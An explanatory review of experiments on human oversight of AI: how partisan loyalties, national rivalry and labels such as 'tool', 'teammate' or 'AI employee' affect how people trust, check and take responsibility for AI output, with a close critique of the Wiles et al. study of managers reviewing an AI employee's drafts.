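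Before the conversation, one group saw no message, and a second read that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to prevent it. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth group read this too, along with facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They also saw a photograph of him with a politician from the party they opposed, either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

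With no warning, agreement with the mistaken claim fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder warning that the AI was biased against the person's side, and by 0.86 after the stronger one, which reduced persuasion by 28%. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. A general warning that an AI may be biased made no detectable difference.

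Strong partisans did not respond noticeably more to the warning than weak ones, and neither did people who disliked the other party most. This counts against the obvious explanation, political loyalty, because social identity theory predicts a bigger response from people who identify more with their group. Participants may instead have taken the warning as information about ChatGPT's reliability. The experiment may also have been too small to detect differences between types of partisan.

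ChatGPT kept nearly three quarters of its influence even after the stronger warning, so an opposed AI can lose some trust and still change many people's minds.

### Whether people check an opposed AI more

DiGiuseppe and Robison also looked at what participants wrote. Those who saw the stronger warning wrote more, argued more, and were no more dismissive of ChatGPT's arguments, which suggests that the warning did not lead them to reject it out of hand. Their response looks a little like the vigilance that people are supposed to show towards outsiders.

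However, ChatGPT always defended the economists' consensus. Someone who argued because they had spotted a weak point and someone who argued because they disliked the other party would both have kept their original belief. If the extra arguing had been good checking, people should have found ChatGPT's case sound and given up the mistaken claim at least as often as before, but they gave it up less often. On the other hand, three short exchanges leave little time to check an economic argument, and the task didn't require anyone to look anything up.

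*Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports a more encouraging result. In randomised trials, 2,500 people evaluated information with the help of different versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Those with a partisan assistant performed better, engaged more and were less biased in their evaluations than those with a neutral one. The benefits were larger when the assistant's bias ran against the user's views. But participants underrated the partisan assistants and overrated the neutral ones, so an organisation that chose an assistant by asking users which one they trusted could pick the less helpful one.

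People's performance can improve without better checking. Suppose a liberal reads a news item whose accuracy deserves 50 points out of 100, and gives it 60 because it flatters liberals. A conservative assistant gives it 40. If the liberal moves halfway towards the assistant's rating, the new rating is 50, which is correct even though nobody has checked any facts. A liberal assistant that also gave it 60 would have left the error in place. People often average their own answer with a machine's, so an opposed AI could improve their judgement just by being wrong in the opposite direction. That would also help explain why giving people two assistants, with biases on either side of their own, closed the gap between how well people did and how highly they thought of the assistants.

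The participants' greater engagement is more consistent with vigilance than with averaging. But DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants were also more engaged, and they were less accurate.

An opposed AI might also receive more scrutiny only because it disagrees with people more often. A liberal who checks every claim they dislike will check a conservative AI more often than a conservative with the same habit would, even if neither knows the AI's politics. This habit misses errors that favor the reviewer's own side. When an AI shares their politics, reviewers would do better to look hardest at the claims they would most like to be true.

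To separate these possibilities, an experimenter could give everyone the same AI answers, half of them containing errors that a linked source would reveal. Participants would be told at random that the AI leans left, leans right or has no known leaning. Some answers should concern politics and others a neutral subject, such as invoice totals. The experimenter would record which sources people opened and which answers they flagged. If people opened more sources for an AI with opposing politics and flagged more wrong answers without flagging more correct ones, they would be checking better. If they flagged more of everything, including the invoices, they would only be more hostile. None of the experiments described here can distinguish the two, because they measured ratings, opinions or overall performance.

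### Loyalty to the people affected

Reviewers can have group loyalties unrelated to the AI. A reviewer of welfare decisions, for example, may regard the software as a neutral tool and still see some applicants as "us" and others as "them".

*Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences*, by Dores Cruz, Starke and colleagues, reports three experiments with 5,798 participants. Each participant made 20 decisions about financial support for locals and immigrants. An algorithm, sometimes systematically biased, recommended a decision, and the participant had the final say. According to the abstract in EASP, participants often failed to correct the algorithm's errors and often made matters worse, and Democrats and Republicans made different kinds of errors.

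It may seem odd that adding a reviewer could increase the number of errors. Suppose an algorithm gets 4 out of 20 cases wrong. A reviewer corrects 2 of those but overturns 3 of the 16 correct recommendations, which leaves 5 errors. When each decision is simply right or wrong, a reviewer reduces errors only if:

r × e > f × (1 − e)

Here e is the algorithm's error rate, r is the share of its wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of its correct recommendations that the reviewer overturns. If the algorithm is wrong 20% of the time and the reviewer overturns 10% of its correct recommendations, the reviewer must correct more than 40% of the wrong ones to reduce the total number of errors. If the algorithm is wrong only 5% of the time, the same reviewer adds more errors than they remove, even if they correct every wrong recommendation. A small partisan tendency to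 overturn correct recommendations therefore does more harm as the algorithm becomes more accurate.

The researchers tried paying people for accuracy and giving them clearer instructions. According to the EASP abstract, the improvements were modest and occurred mainly among Democrats. The preprint's abstract reports that reviewers made fewer errors with these measures but still more than the algorithm did.

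One reason payment might do so little is that a reviewer may not weigh everyone's losses equally when estimating L, the loss an error would cause in the checking model. Take a reviewer who feels fully responsible, expects 5% of recommendations to be wrong and needs $30 worth of time to check one. If the reviewer puts the loss from a wrongly refused payment at $1,000 for one group of applicants and $500 for another, a check is worth $50 for the first group and $25 for the second. The reviewer therefore checks the first group's files and skips the second's, without deciding to discriminate. The reviewer would check both only if the penalty exceeded $100 per error, which is more than a typical online experiment would impose. Clearer instructions wouldn't change this calculation, though they would help a reviewer who had misunderstood the rules.

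That explanation covers errors that reviewers miss, but not correct recommendations that they overturn. When reviewers overturn a correct recommendation, they have presumably looked at the case and preferred a different outcome, and some would say they were applying a better policy. An experiment has to define one policy as correct to count errors. In a real welfare office, the law defines the correct policy, and reviewers who dislike it aren't entitled to depart from it in individual cases.

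Professionals show similar loyalties. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 people working in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Participants had either no AI, a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

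Participants followed the two AIs equally often. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Before seeing any applicants, both Germans and Italians had said they preferred people of their own nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people went along with discrimination when the AI suggested it and overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences.

A less damning explanation for some of this is that following the generic AI may have been more profitable. It had predicted applicants' performance somewhat better in testing (about 91% accuracy against 85%), and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so a similar incentive may operate at work.

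*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports an experiment in which 904 people were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about the group concerned, with no significant difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from a human expert. That supports the idea that the loyalty or prejudice was directed at the people affected. But 1,345 civil servants, tested soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system, didn't favour stereotypical advice in the same way. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, a vivid example of the harm may work better than a small bonus, although civil servants might have differed from the public even without the scandal.

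In all these cases, changing what people call the AI would probably help little. A reviewer who favours applicants from their own country can do so whether the recommendation comes from a "tool", a "teammate" or a human colleague.

### Fear of a rival country's AI

National loyalty can also affect the rules that require oversight. In another abstract from EASP's conference programme, Veitch, Claessens and Everett examined whether people become more willing to loosen AI regulation at home when they fear AI from a rival country. They ran four studies in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

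In the first study, of 913 people, those who felt more threatened by another group's AI were more likely to endorse deregulation. The same was true of people who trusted AI more, people who preferred that some groups dominate others, and people high in collective narcissism, the belief that one's group is exceptional but insufficiently recognised. These are correlations, and people who already dislike regulation may accept warnings about foreign AI because the warnings support their view.

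In the next two studies, with 762 people, appeals that stressed the danger of AI development by an outgroup made people feel more threatened but didn't increase their explicit support for deregulation. In the last study, with 595 people, such appeals did increase consent to revoking regulations. The change came through what the researchers call soft attitudes, such as tolerating the decision, accepting it and thinking well of the leader who made it.

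The difference between support and consent helps explain opinion polls on AI, in which large majorities favour caution. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that citizens in all seven countries it studied preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation. In the UK survey, only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries on AI if that meant lighter rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most American voters would choose stricter rules even if China might take the lead, although Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents.

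A government can repeal a safety rule without reversing those majorities, as long as people who like the rule put up with losing it. Veitch and colleagues' results suggest that talk of a foreign threat can make people more willing to do so. Their studies measured attitudes, not votes or protests, so they don't show how much a government could get away with.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the corresponding problem between governments, in which major powers that see AI as a race become wary of binding limits that might restrain them more than their rivals. Voters in two countries could each accept weaker rules because they fear the other country's AI. But those rules would have governed AI in their own country, and a rival's progress is not evidence that domestic systems need less checking.

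## Calling an AI a tool or a teammate: effects on trust and acceptance

Employers can choose what to call an AI. Asana and Microsoft already present their AI agents as teammates, according to *Teammate or tool?* (Hoffa, 2026), a profile of the Purdue University psychologist Alexandra Harris-Watson. Harris-Watson thinks most firms use the word because they expect it to improve cooperation, but she says research hasn't yet shown a benefit. Experiments on the word have found mixed effects on trust, and they have mostly measured what people think of the AI rather than how they check it.

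### Working live with a "teammate"

Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences*, had 778 people work online with a commercial large language model on a real-time task in which the person and the model depended on each other. The researchers presented the model to some people as a tool and to others as a teammate. People for whom it was presented as a teammate trusted it more and talked to it in a more positive tone.

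In the 1996 desert experiment, by contrast, sharing a team name with the computer had no effect beyond that of being evaluated together. The difference may arise because a language model responds to how people talk to it, while the 1996 computer made the same comments to everyone. Someone who writes warmly to a "teammate" may get warmer replies than someone who types orders to a "tool", and those replies could raise trust further. Giving everyone the same scripted replies would show how much of the new effect comes from the label alone.

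Flathmann and colleagues also measured trust, acceptance and perceived performance, which are attitudes. The tone of a conversation is behaviour, but it has more to do with manners than with oversight. A manager could thank ALEX-3 for every draft and still check the invoice totals. Their abstract lists no measure of whether people caught the model's mistakes.

### Being told and believing

People may not see an AI as a teammate just because their organisation calls it one. Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson (2026), in *What’s in a Name?*, therefore distinguish role presentation (what an organisation calls the AI) from role perception (what a person takes it to be). They ran one study of perception and two of presentation.

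The first study surveyed 751 American employees who used AI at work at least once a week. Each thought of one AI system and rated how far they considered it a tool, a support and a teammate. Those who saw it more as a teammate credited it with more agency (planning and acting) and conscious experience (feeling). Seeing the AI as a teammate had only positive links with acceptance.

This doesn't show that the perception caused the acceptance, because trust may come first, as it seemed to in Oberhofer's teams. The survey also left out anyone who had tried an AI teammate, disliked it and stopped using it.

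In the second study, 485 students imagined that either an AI or a human was joining their team. The scenario called the newcomer a "teammate" or a "support", which replaced "tool" because that would be an odd word for a person. Students rated the AI's agency at 4.68 out of 7 when it was called a teammate and 4.35 when it was called a support, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .062). The label didn't reliably change how much conscious experience they attributed to the AI.

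The label did not change how students saw a human newcomer's mind, perhaps because they already knew roughly what a human colleague can think and feel. They were less sure about an AI, so the label could influence them more. If this explanation is right, labels should matter most for unfamiliar systems.

The third study, with 505 students, tested the sharper contrast between "tool" and "teammate", and only for an AI. This time, students attributed more agency and more conscious experience to the AI when it was called a "teammate".

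### Two effects in opposite directions

The third study also found that the word "teammate" affected acceptance in two opposite ways. It led students to see more agency in the AI, and students who saw more agency found the AI more useful and easier to interact with, and were more willing to interact with it. But among students who saw equal amounts of mind in the AI, those who had read "teammate" accepted it less than those who had read "tool". The table gives both effects in points on the rating scales.

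| Outcome | Effect of "teammate" through perceived agency | Effect of "teammate" with perceived mind held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 |
| Ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 |
| Intention to interact | +0.13 | −0.35 |

Statisticians call this pattern inconsistent mediation. The two effects partly cancel each other, so comparing the labels directly showed no reliable difference on two of the three outcomes. An experimenter who made only that comparison might have concluded that the label didn't matter.

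The teammate label also raised trust by leading people to see more of a mind in the AI. People who saw more agency in it had more cognitive trust (confidence that it is reliable), and those who saw more conscious experience had more affective trust (a belief that it cares). In the checking model, cognitive trust would lower the error rate a reviewer expects, and perceived agency might lower the reviewer's share of the blame. A manager could therefore resent having to call ALEX-3 a teammate and use it less often, yet still read its drafts less carefully.

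Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that the negative effect may come from threat or job insecurity, but they didn't measure either. In Hoffa's profile, Harris-Watson says people usually react negatively to the idea of AI teammates because it makes them worry about their jobs and about whether giving software the status of a worker devalues them.

Comparing students who gave the AI the same agency rating can also be misleading. Suppose two students both rate its agency at 5. One has read that the AI is a teammate, which raised the rating slightly. The other has read that it is a tool, so the same rating suggests that this student already thought highly of AI and would probably find it useful whatever it was called. The first student would look less enthusiastic by comparison, even if the word "teammate" had put nobody off. To rule this out, researchers would have to vary perceived mind directly,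 for instance by describing the AI's abilities differently under each label.

The negative effects also didn't appear consistently across the three studies. The researchers excluded nearly half of the students in each experiment (391 of 876 and 445 of 950) for failing attention or comprehension checks. Employees who skim an email about their new AI teammate may be more like the excluded students than the ones who stayed in.

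The kind of mind a label implies may affect how people react to an AI. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, found that, on average, sentience changed people's reactions to an AI more than autonomy did. "Teammate" can suggest both. A firm that only wants staff to know that a system can finish a task alone could say that without hinting that the system has feelings.

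### When people ignore the label

Calling an AI a tool or a teammate doesn't always change what people think it is. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein, Zimber and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine a working day in recruitment or science with help from an AI described as either a tool or a teammate. About 150 people read one of these two versions.

Both groups saw the AI more as a tool than as a teammate. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who read the tool version rated the AI 4.57 as a tool and 2.56 as a teammate, while people who read the teammate version rated it 4.48 and 2.68. On a scale from 1 (pure tool) to 100 (pure teammate), the averages were 28 and 31. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that their descriptions may have been too similar, or that a short text couldn't overcome what people already believed about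 AI.

Hoffmann and colleagues then looked at how each person saw the AI, instead of how it had been described to them. People who saw it as a teammate reported much more team cohesion, with a correlation of .80. But the two scales may measure nearly the same thing. One included the statement "The AI and I together form a social unit", and the other "I have a good relationship with the AI". The researchers acknowledge this overlap, and also that they ran this analysis after finding that the descriptions had little effect.

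The study's cohesion scale touches on oversight because it covers people's willingness to correct mistakes in the team, which is the opposite of leniency if people do what they say. But nobody in the study had a mistake to correct, and a reviewer who is willing to correct errors still has to notice them.

The earlier experiments in *The Purposeful Presentation of AI Teammates* (Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues, 2024) also asked people about AI they hadn't worked with. Calling the AI a tool instead of a teammate slightly eased worries about job security and made people slightly more open to adopting it. People accepted an AI that had equal responsibility for a task, but felt less secure in their jobs as its responsibility grew. In a second experiment, presenting the AI's abilities as supported by coworkers' endorsements and the person's own past experience reduced this harm.

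These results seem to conflict with the live experiment, in which "teammate" did better. People who read about an AI teammate can only imagine how it might affect their jobs, while people who work with one also learn whether it helps. The two kinds of study also measure different things, since someone can trust a system's answers and still not want it hired.

### Machines, tools and companions

"Companion" is another social label for AI. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which people watched one of three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Others saw no video. The machine video explained how the models generate text, the tool video described the tasks they suit, and the companion video presented them as possible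 social partners with intentions.

Among 470 people, those who saw the companion video credited the models with more thought and emotion than everyone else did, but trusted the models' output less than those who saw the tool video (4.31 against 4.77 out of 7). An AI can therefore seem to have more of a mind without seeming more accurate, although the link between agency and cognitive trust might suggest otherwise. This result may not apply to AI presented as a teammate, because people may expect a colleague to be good at the job rather than good company.

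Nine months later, the researchers tested how much 604 new people relied on an AI. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, Theta might say that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then add that diving there is banned.

The videos made no detectable difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The rate was between 74% and 77% in all four groups, including the people who had seen no video. The machine video did change how people responded to contradictions:

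| Group | Agreed with Theta when it was consistent | Agreed with Theta when it contradicted itself |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 85% | 62% |
| Saw the machine video | 87% | 57% |

This is closer to checking than anything in the tool-or-teammate experiments, because people had to notice that something was wrong with the text. The machine video made people more suspicious of bad reasoning, which would be useful wherever bad reasoning is a sign of a wrong answer. But Theta's contradictory answers were right as often as its consistent ones, so rejecting them threw away as many right answers as wrong ones.

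Using the AI also weakened some of the beliefs. People who had seen the companion or tool video credited language models with less thinking ability if they had already answered the questions with Theta. This happened after only eight questions with an unreliable assistant, so a label's effect might not last through months of daily use unless the system's behaviour supports the label.

### The design dispute

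Researchers disagreed about whether a computer should be a colleague or a tool long before anyone tested the effects of those labels. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field, traces the disagreement to two proposals. In 1960 J. C. R. Licklider proposed a "man-computer symbiosis", in which person and machine make decisions together. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed "augmenting human intellect", in which the machine extends the abilities of a person who remains in control.

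Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots would probably fail as teammates. They compared robots with what human teams need from their members and concluded that robots lack a sense of self and humanlike mental models, meaning a working picture of the task and of what the others know and intend. They expected that robots might therefore prove untrustworthy and that people would reject them as teammates. They recommended looking for other ways to organise groups of people and robots.

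Nass had also helped run the 1996 experiment in which students felt part of a team with a computer. The two positions are compatible, because people can feel that a machine is their teammate even if it can't do what a teammate must do. That could weaken oversight, because people might rely on the machine to warn them about something it hasn't understood.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that designers who aim for a teammate end up imitating people, when they could build powerful tools that leave people in control and clearly responsible. He argues that a highly automated system can still give people a high degree of control. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure but lets the photographer decide what to shoot. In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team*, Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington also calls it a mistake to describe AI as a partner,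 because people have feelings to consider, whereas with an AI only the answers matter.

Supporters of human-autonomy teaming, the field that studies people and autonomous systems as teams, reply that a teammate doesn't have to think like a human. *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a discussion among human factors specialists, notes that they often cite search and rescue dogs as an example. A dog doesn't understand a missing-person report, but it can smell what its handler can't, and the two coordinate closely. The comparison doesn't support relaxed oversight, however, because handlers train and test their dogs and leave the decision to end a search to people.

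People can want AI as a partner and still want to supervise it. Karen Panetta of Tufts University, also quoted by Communications of the ACM, considers partnering with AI essential but would not let it make decisions without humans in the loop.

Some definitions of a teammate involve less supervision. Harris-Watson and colleagues cite one that requires an AI to reach at least level five on a ten-level scale of autonomy. They describe that level as allowing little or no human oversight, but on the original scale, a level-five system still waits for a person's approval before it acts, and only higher levels remove that step. If "teammate" means a system that acts without approval, a firm that uses the word for software whose every draft a person must approve misinforms its reviewers about their job.

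Two papers propose terms between "tool" and "teammate". *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* suggests "sidekick" for a system that does work and helps others do it, and reports that the idea led to new design considerations in intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance and missile defence. *What's in a Name?* recommends "support" or "assistant" to get some of the benefits of "teammate" without the risks. This recommendation goes a little beyond the evidence, because neither of the paper's experiments compared "support" with "tool".

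### What each side would need to show

The title question of *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a collection of essays on the dispute, is about how to make AI rather than what to call it. An AI can be more like a teammate because it volunteers information, keeps track of what others are doing or acts without being asked. The experiments on labels changed how the AI was described but little or none of this behavior, so they can't show whether Groom and Nass were right about what machines lack, or whether Shneiderman is right about what designers should build.

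To separate the effect of the label from the effect of the AI's behavior, researchers could build two versions of the same AI, one that raises problems unprompted and one that waits for questions, and describe each version as a tool to half the participants and as a teammate to the rest. The AI would need to make mistakes that the researchers know about, and the experiment would need to last long enough for people to get used to the AI.

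To support their case, opponents of the teammate idea would need to find that people with the teammate version catch fewer errors, or become less sure who is responsible for them, when the AI is equally accurate in every condition. Lower acceptance wouldn't be enough, because people might be rejecting the label rather than the design. Opponents would also need to test current systems. Researchers can measure whether a modern language model can keep track of what a colleague knows, and the robots of 2007 are poor evidence about that.

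Supporters of calling an AI a teammate would need to show that the label improves people's results, including on tasks where the AI is wrong. Higher trust and friendlier messages don't establish that. Suppose an AI produces 100 pieces of work, 90 of them correct. People who treat it as a tool use 80 of the correct ones and catch 7 of the 10 errors. People who treat it as a teammate use 88 of the correct ones but catch only 4 errors. Treating it as a teammate therefore adds 8 correct pieces of work and 3 errors, which is better only if the harm from an error is less than about 2.7 times the benefit of a correct piece of work. That could easily be true for a team collecting ideas for an advertisement, but not for a pharmacy checking doses.

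## Managers reviewing the work of an "AI employee"

Wiles and colleagues planted errors in office documents and counted how many of them managers caught. Most other experiments on labels have asked people what they think of an AI.

### AI agents on organisation charts

The researchers, from Boston University and the research arm of the consulting firm BCG, surveyed 1,261 people in human resources (HR) and finance who manage staff or review other people's work. All worked in the private sector, about 85% of them in the United States. Of those surveyed, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on an organisation chart or on a "work chart", which shows people and AI agents together.

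Wiles and colleagues illustrate what such an agent might do with one called Heath Ledger, which handles a finance department's invoices and has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches each invoice to a purchase order, recommends whether to approve, reject or hold the payment, and asks for missing paperwork without being told to. It can't release any money until a manager signs off, and this last check fails if the manager is careless.

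Firms that include AI on their organisation chart don't necessarily see it as a colleague. Among managers at these firms, 51% said their organisation presented AI as a teammate, but 76% said it presented AI as a tool, so many must have heard both. These managers were also twice as likely as others to say their organisation discouraged the use of AI (18% against 9%). They tended to be more junior and to work at larger firms.

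The 23% isn't a reliable estimate for firms in general, because the researchers recruited managers through an expert network, a company that supplies professionals for paid research. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used a more representative sample when it surveyed 1,106 employed American adults in July 2026. One in five said that AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. This doesn't show how many firms put AI on an organisation chart, but it suggests that many use AI for work that people used to do. Executives may already think of AI as an employee, since 76% of those in a 2025 study cited by Fortune (2026) viewed AI agents more as coworkers.

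### The experiment

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers came back for the main task. Wiles and colleagues dropped 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813. The paper dates all this to January 2025, but Bedard's registration shows that the trial ran in January 2026.

Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents, which were job descriptions for HR managers and budgets for finance managers. The drafts and their errors were the same for everyone in a field, and only the introduction differed:

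- The 261 managers in the tool group read that "you used an AI tool" to draft the documents, and that they had "recently started using" it.
- The 274 in the AI employee group read that "ALEX-3, your AI employee", a direct report for the past six months, had drafted them.
- The 278 in the human employee group read almost the same about Alex, "a recent hire" from a similar job elsewhere.

Afterwards, the managers said whether they wanted someone else to review the documents too. The main measure of escalation was their answer to the version of this question in which asking for another reviewer could win or lose them three reward tickets, depending on how well they had reviewed. They also divided the 100 points of responsibility.

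### What the label changed

On average, the AI employee label changed managers' reviews very little. Managers in the tool group caught 41% of the errors and had an F1 score, which combines errors caught with false alarms, of 0.48. The label lowered F1 by 0.003, and the margin of error rules out an average change of more than about 0.04 in either direction. Requests for a second review rose by only 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most managers noticed the label. At firms without AI on their charts, about 89% of those in the AI employee group correctly recalled who had written the drafts.

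The results were different for managers whose firms already had AI agents on their charts:

| Measure | With the tool label | Reported effect of the AI employee label |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Share of errors caught (recall) | 0.37 | −0.07 |
| Share of flags that were correct (precision) | 0.70 | −0.08 |
| Asked for a second review despite the possible penalty | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility the manager took | 51 points | −9 points |
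| Responsibility given to the AI | 19 points | +8 points |

Taking the averages at face value, managers with the tool label caught 37 out of every 100 errors and raised about 16 false alarms, while those with the AI employee label caught 30 and raised about 18. This looks more like less careful reading than leniency toward a colleague, because more lenient managers should have been correct more often when they did flag something, and these managers were correct less often. But the difference between the two kinds of firm in the share of flags that were correct was not statistically significant, so this is only a hint.

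Most managers in this experiment missed more than half the errors, so asking for help was usually the right decision. At the firms with AI on their charts, the label made managers' decisions about whether to escalate match their actual performance about 17 percentage points more often. Some of the rise in escalation may still have come from managers "kicking it down the road", as Wiles describes it in an interview for Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

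Extra escalation could make up for the missed errors. Suppose that a second reviewer catches 37% of the errors the first one missed, and that managers escalate good and bad reviews alike. With the tool label, the first manager catches 37% and escalates half the time, so the two reviewers together catch about 49% of the errors. With the AI employee label, the first manager catches 30% and escalates 72% of the time, so the total is again about 49%. The firm gets the same quality but pays for 22 more second reviews per 100 drafts. If the second reviewer also reads that ALEX-3 wrote the draft, and catches only 30% of the remaining errors, the total drops to 45%.

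### The accountability wedge as measured

One manager interviewed for the study pointed out that nobody was going to give the AI a bad performance review or withhold its bonus, then said that when the AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Krass quotes another manager, whose firm has an agent called Kevin. People there ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

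The points that managers gave to the AI roughly measure this accountability wedge. At firms with AI on their charts, the researchers estimate that the AI's share rose from 19 points when it was called a "tool" to about 27 when it was called an "employee". The label widened an existing wedge, since even the "tool" took nearly a fifth of the responsibility. When managers reviewed the work of the human Alex, they gave the AI essentially nothing and their team about 35 points. A firm can at least act on the team's share by retraining or disciplining the people on it.

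Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers check less because they feel less responsible, which in the checking model is a fall in s, the manager's share of the blame. There is some evidence against the other possibility, a fall in p, the error rate the manager expects. If the label had led managers at these firms to expect fewer errors, it should also have made them more confident in signing off the documents, and it did not reliably do so. But the researchers didn't ask managers what error rate they expected.

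Another result in the study makes the blame explanation less convincing. Managers at smaller firms gave the AI 5.5 more points of blame when it was presented as an "employee", a statistically reliable increase. Yet they caught errors just as well (F1 rose by 0.005) and asked for no more second reviews. People can apparently shift some of the blame to an AI and still check its work.

### Comparison with a human employee

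Unlike the tool, ALEX-3 had six months on the job and had drafted the documents alone. Both were also true of the human Alex, so if either detail explained the drop in checking, checking should have dropped for Alex too.

Across all firms, managers reviewed Alex's drafts about as well as the tool's (a difference in F1 of 0.001), and those at firms with AI on their charts showed no drop either. This is fairly good evidence that delegation alone wasn't the cause. It doesn't completely rule out the six months as the cause, since a manager might see half a year of service as proof that software works but expect a recent hire to still be learning.

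Group loyalty doesn't explain this result well. Alex is human, has a job title and belongs to the manager's team, so Alex fits the ingroup better than ALEX-3 does. If managers were lenient towards their ingroup, they should have been most lenient with Alex. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat an AI employee as something new, which has too much standing to count as a tool but doesn't get the supervision a person would. They didn't ask whether managers felt that ALEX-3 was part of their group, so the study can't show whether any such feeling made a difference.

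### How far to trust the subgroup result

The effects at firms with AI on their org charts are based on few people. If 23% of each group worked at such firms, there were about 60 managers with the tool label, 63 with the AI employee label and 64 with the human label. The F1 figures cover fewer, perhaps 55 in each group, because 100 of the 813 managers have no F1 score. The 22-point rise in escalation is about 14 managers. Bedard's registered plan was for about 260 people per group, which is plenty for measuring an average effect but not for measuring an effect among a quarter of them.

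The charts in the paper show 90% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% ones. For some results, the 90% interval excludes zero but the 95% interval includes it. The label's effect on managers' own share of the blame differed by 9.8 points between the two kinds of firm. The 90% interval for that difference runs from about 1 to 18 points, but the 95% interval runs from just below zero to 20. The 95% interval for the difference in F1 excludes zero but is very wide, from 0.01 to 0.16.

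A less visible problem is that the headline effects rely on an assumption, not on a direct comparison of the 63 managers with the 60. To gain precision, Wiles and colleagues assumed that the difference between the two kinds of firm would be the same whether managers reviewed a tool's work or a human's, because they saw no strong reason to expect otherwise. But for blame, the assumption can't be right. In the tool group, managers at firms with AI on their charts gave the AI 19 points of blame and other managers gave it 12. In the human group, both kinds of manager gave it practically none, because no AI was involved. Averaging a gap of 7 with a gap of 0 understates the baseline difference between firms, which makes the label's effect look too large.

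The published averages allow a rough correction:

| Measure, at firms with AI on their charts | Reported effect | Approximate effect in a direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Costly requests for a second review | +22 points | +19 points |
| Responsibility the manager took | −9 points | −5 points |
| Responsibility given to the AI | +8 points | +6 points |

These corrected figures leave out the paper's small adjustments for factors such as each manager's earlier test score, so they could be off by about a point. They all go in the same direction as the reported effects. But with about 55 managers in each group, the gap in F1 would have to be nearly 0.08 to be statistically significant, and it is smaller than that. The rise in escalation would probably still be significant.

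The same assumption weakens the formal comparison with the human employee. Wiles and colleagues present this comparison as a separate test, but its key figures match those from the comparison with the tool to three decimal places. It is the same model with a different reference group, so it adds no independent support. The simple observation that managers didn't check Alex's work less carefully is better evidence.

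It is also unclear whether the researchers planned this subgroup analysis before seeing the data. The public part of Bedard's registration lists the three labels and the main outcomes but not organisation charts, and the full analysis plan is closed to the public. In the paper, Wiles and colleagues say that they preregistered the outcomes, but they don't say the same of the subgroup. They did ask about charts before the experiment began, and they have a theory of why charts should matter, which is that an "AI employee" may sound like marketing until a firm writes it into its formal structure. Still, anyone who splits a sample in several ways will sometimes find an effect by chance. The escalation result would remain significant after a standard correction for about ten such tests, but the F1 result wouldn't after a correction for two.

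Even if the effects are real, they don't show that putting AI on a chart makes managers careless. Wiles and colleagues assigned the labels at random, but firms chose whether to put AI on their charts. Something else about those firms could make their managers respond to the label. They may have more layers of review, so a manager can safely leave errors for the next person, or their managers may have worked with accurate AI agents.

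The researchers tested three alternative explanations: whether the manager used AI daily, whether the firm was in the technology industry, and whether it had more than 1,000 employees. None of these reproduced the combination of worse checking, more escalation and shifted blame, which makes it less likely that having AI on the chart is just a sign of enthusiasm for AI or of a big company. They didn't report the same check for seniority, although 43% of the managers at firms with AI on their charts were below director level, compared with 30% elsewhere. Nor did they report whether the label had a similar effect on managers whose leaders call AI a teammate, as it should if the label works because of official endorsement.

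### Why some reports give 16% and others 18%

The 16% is the relative fall in F1 (0.069 out of 0.44). It appears in the March 2026 draft of the paper and in the abstract for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026). A July 2026 version with a new subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, also gives 16%, according to *Human Resources Director*.

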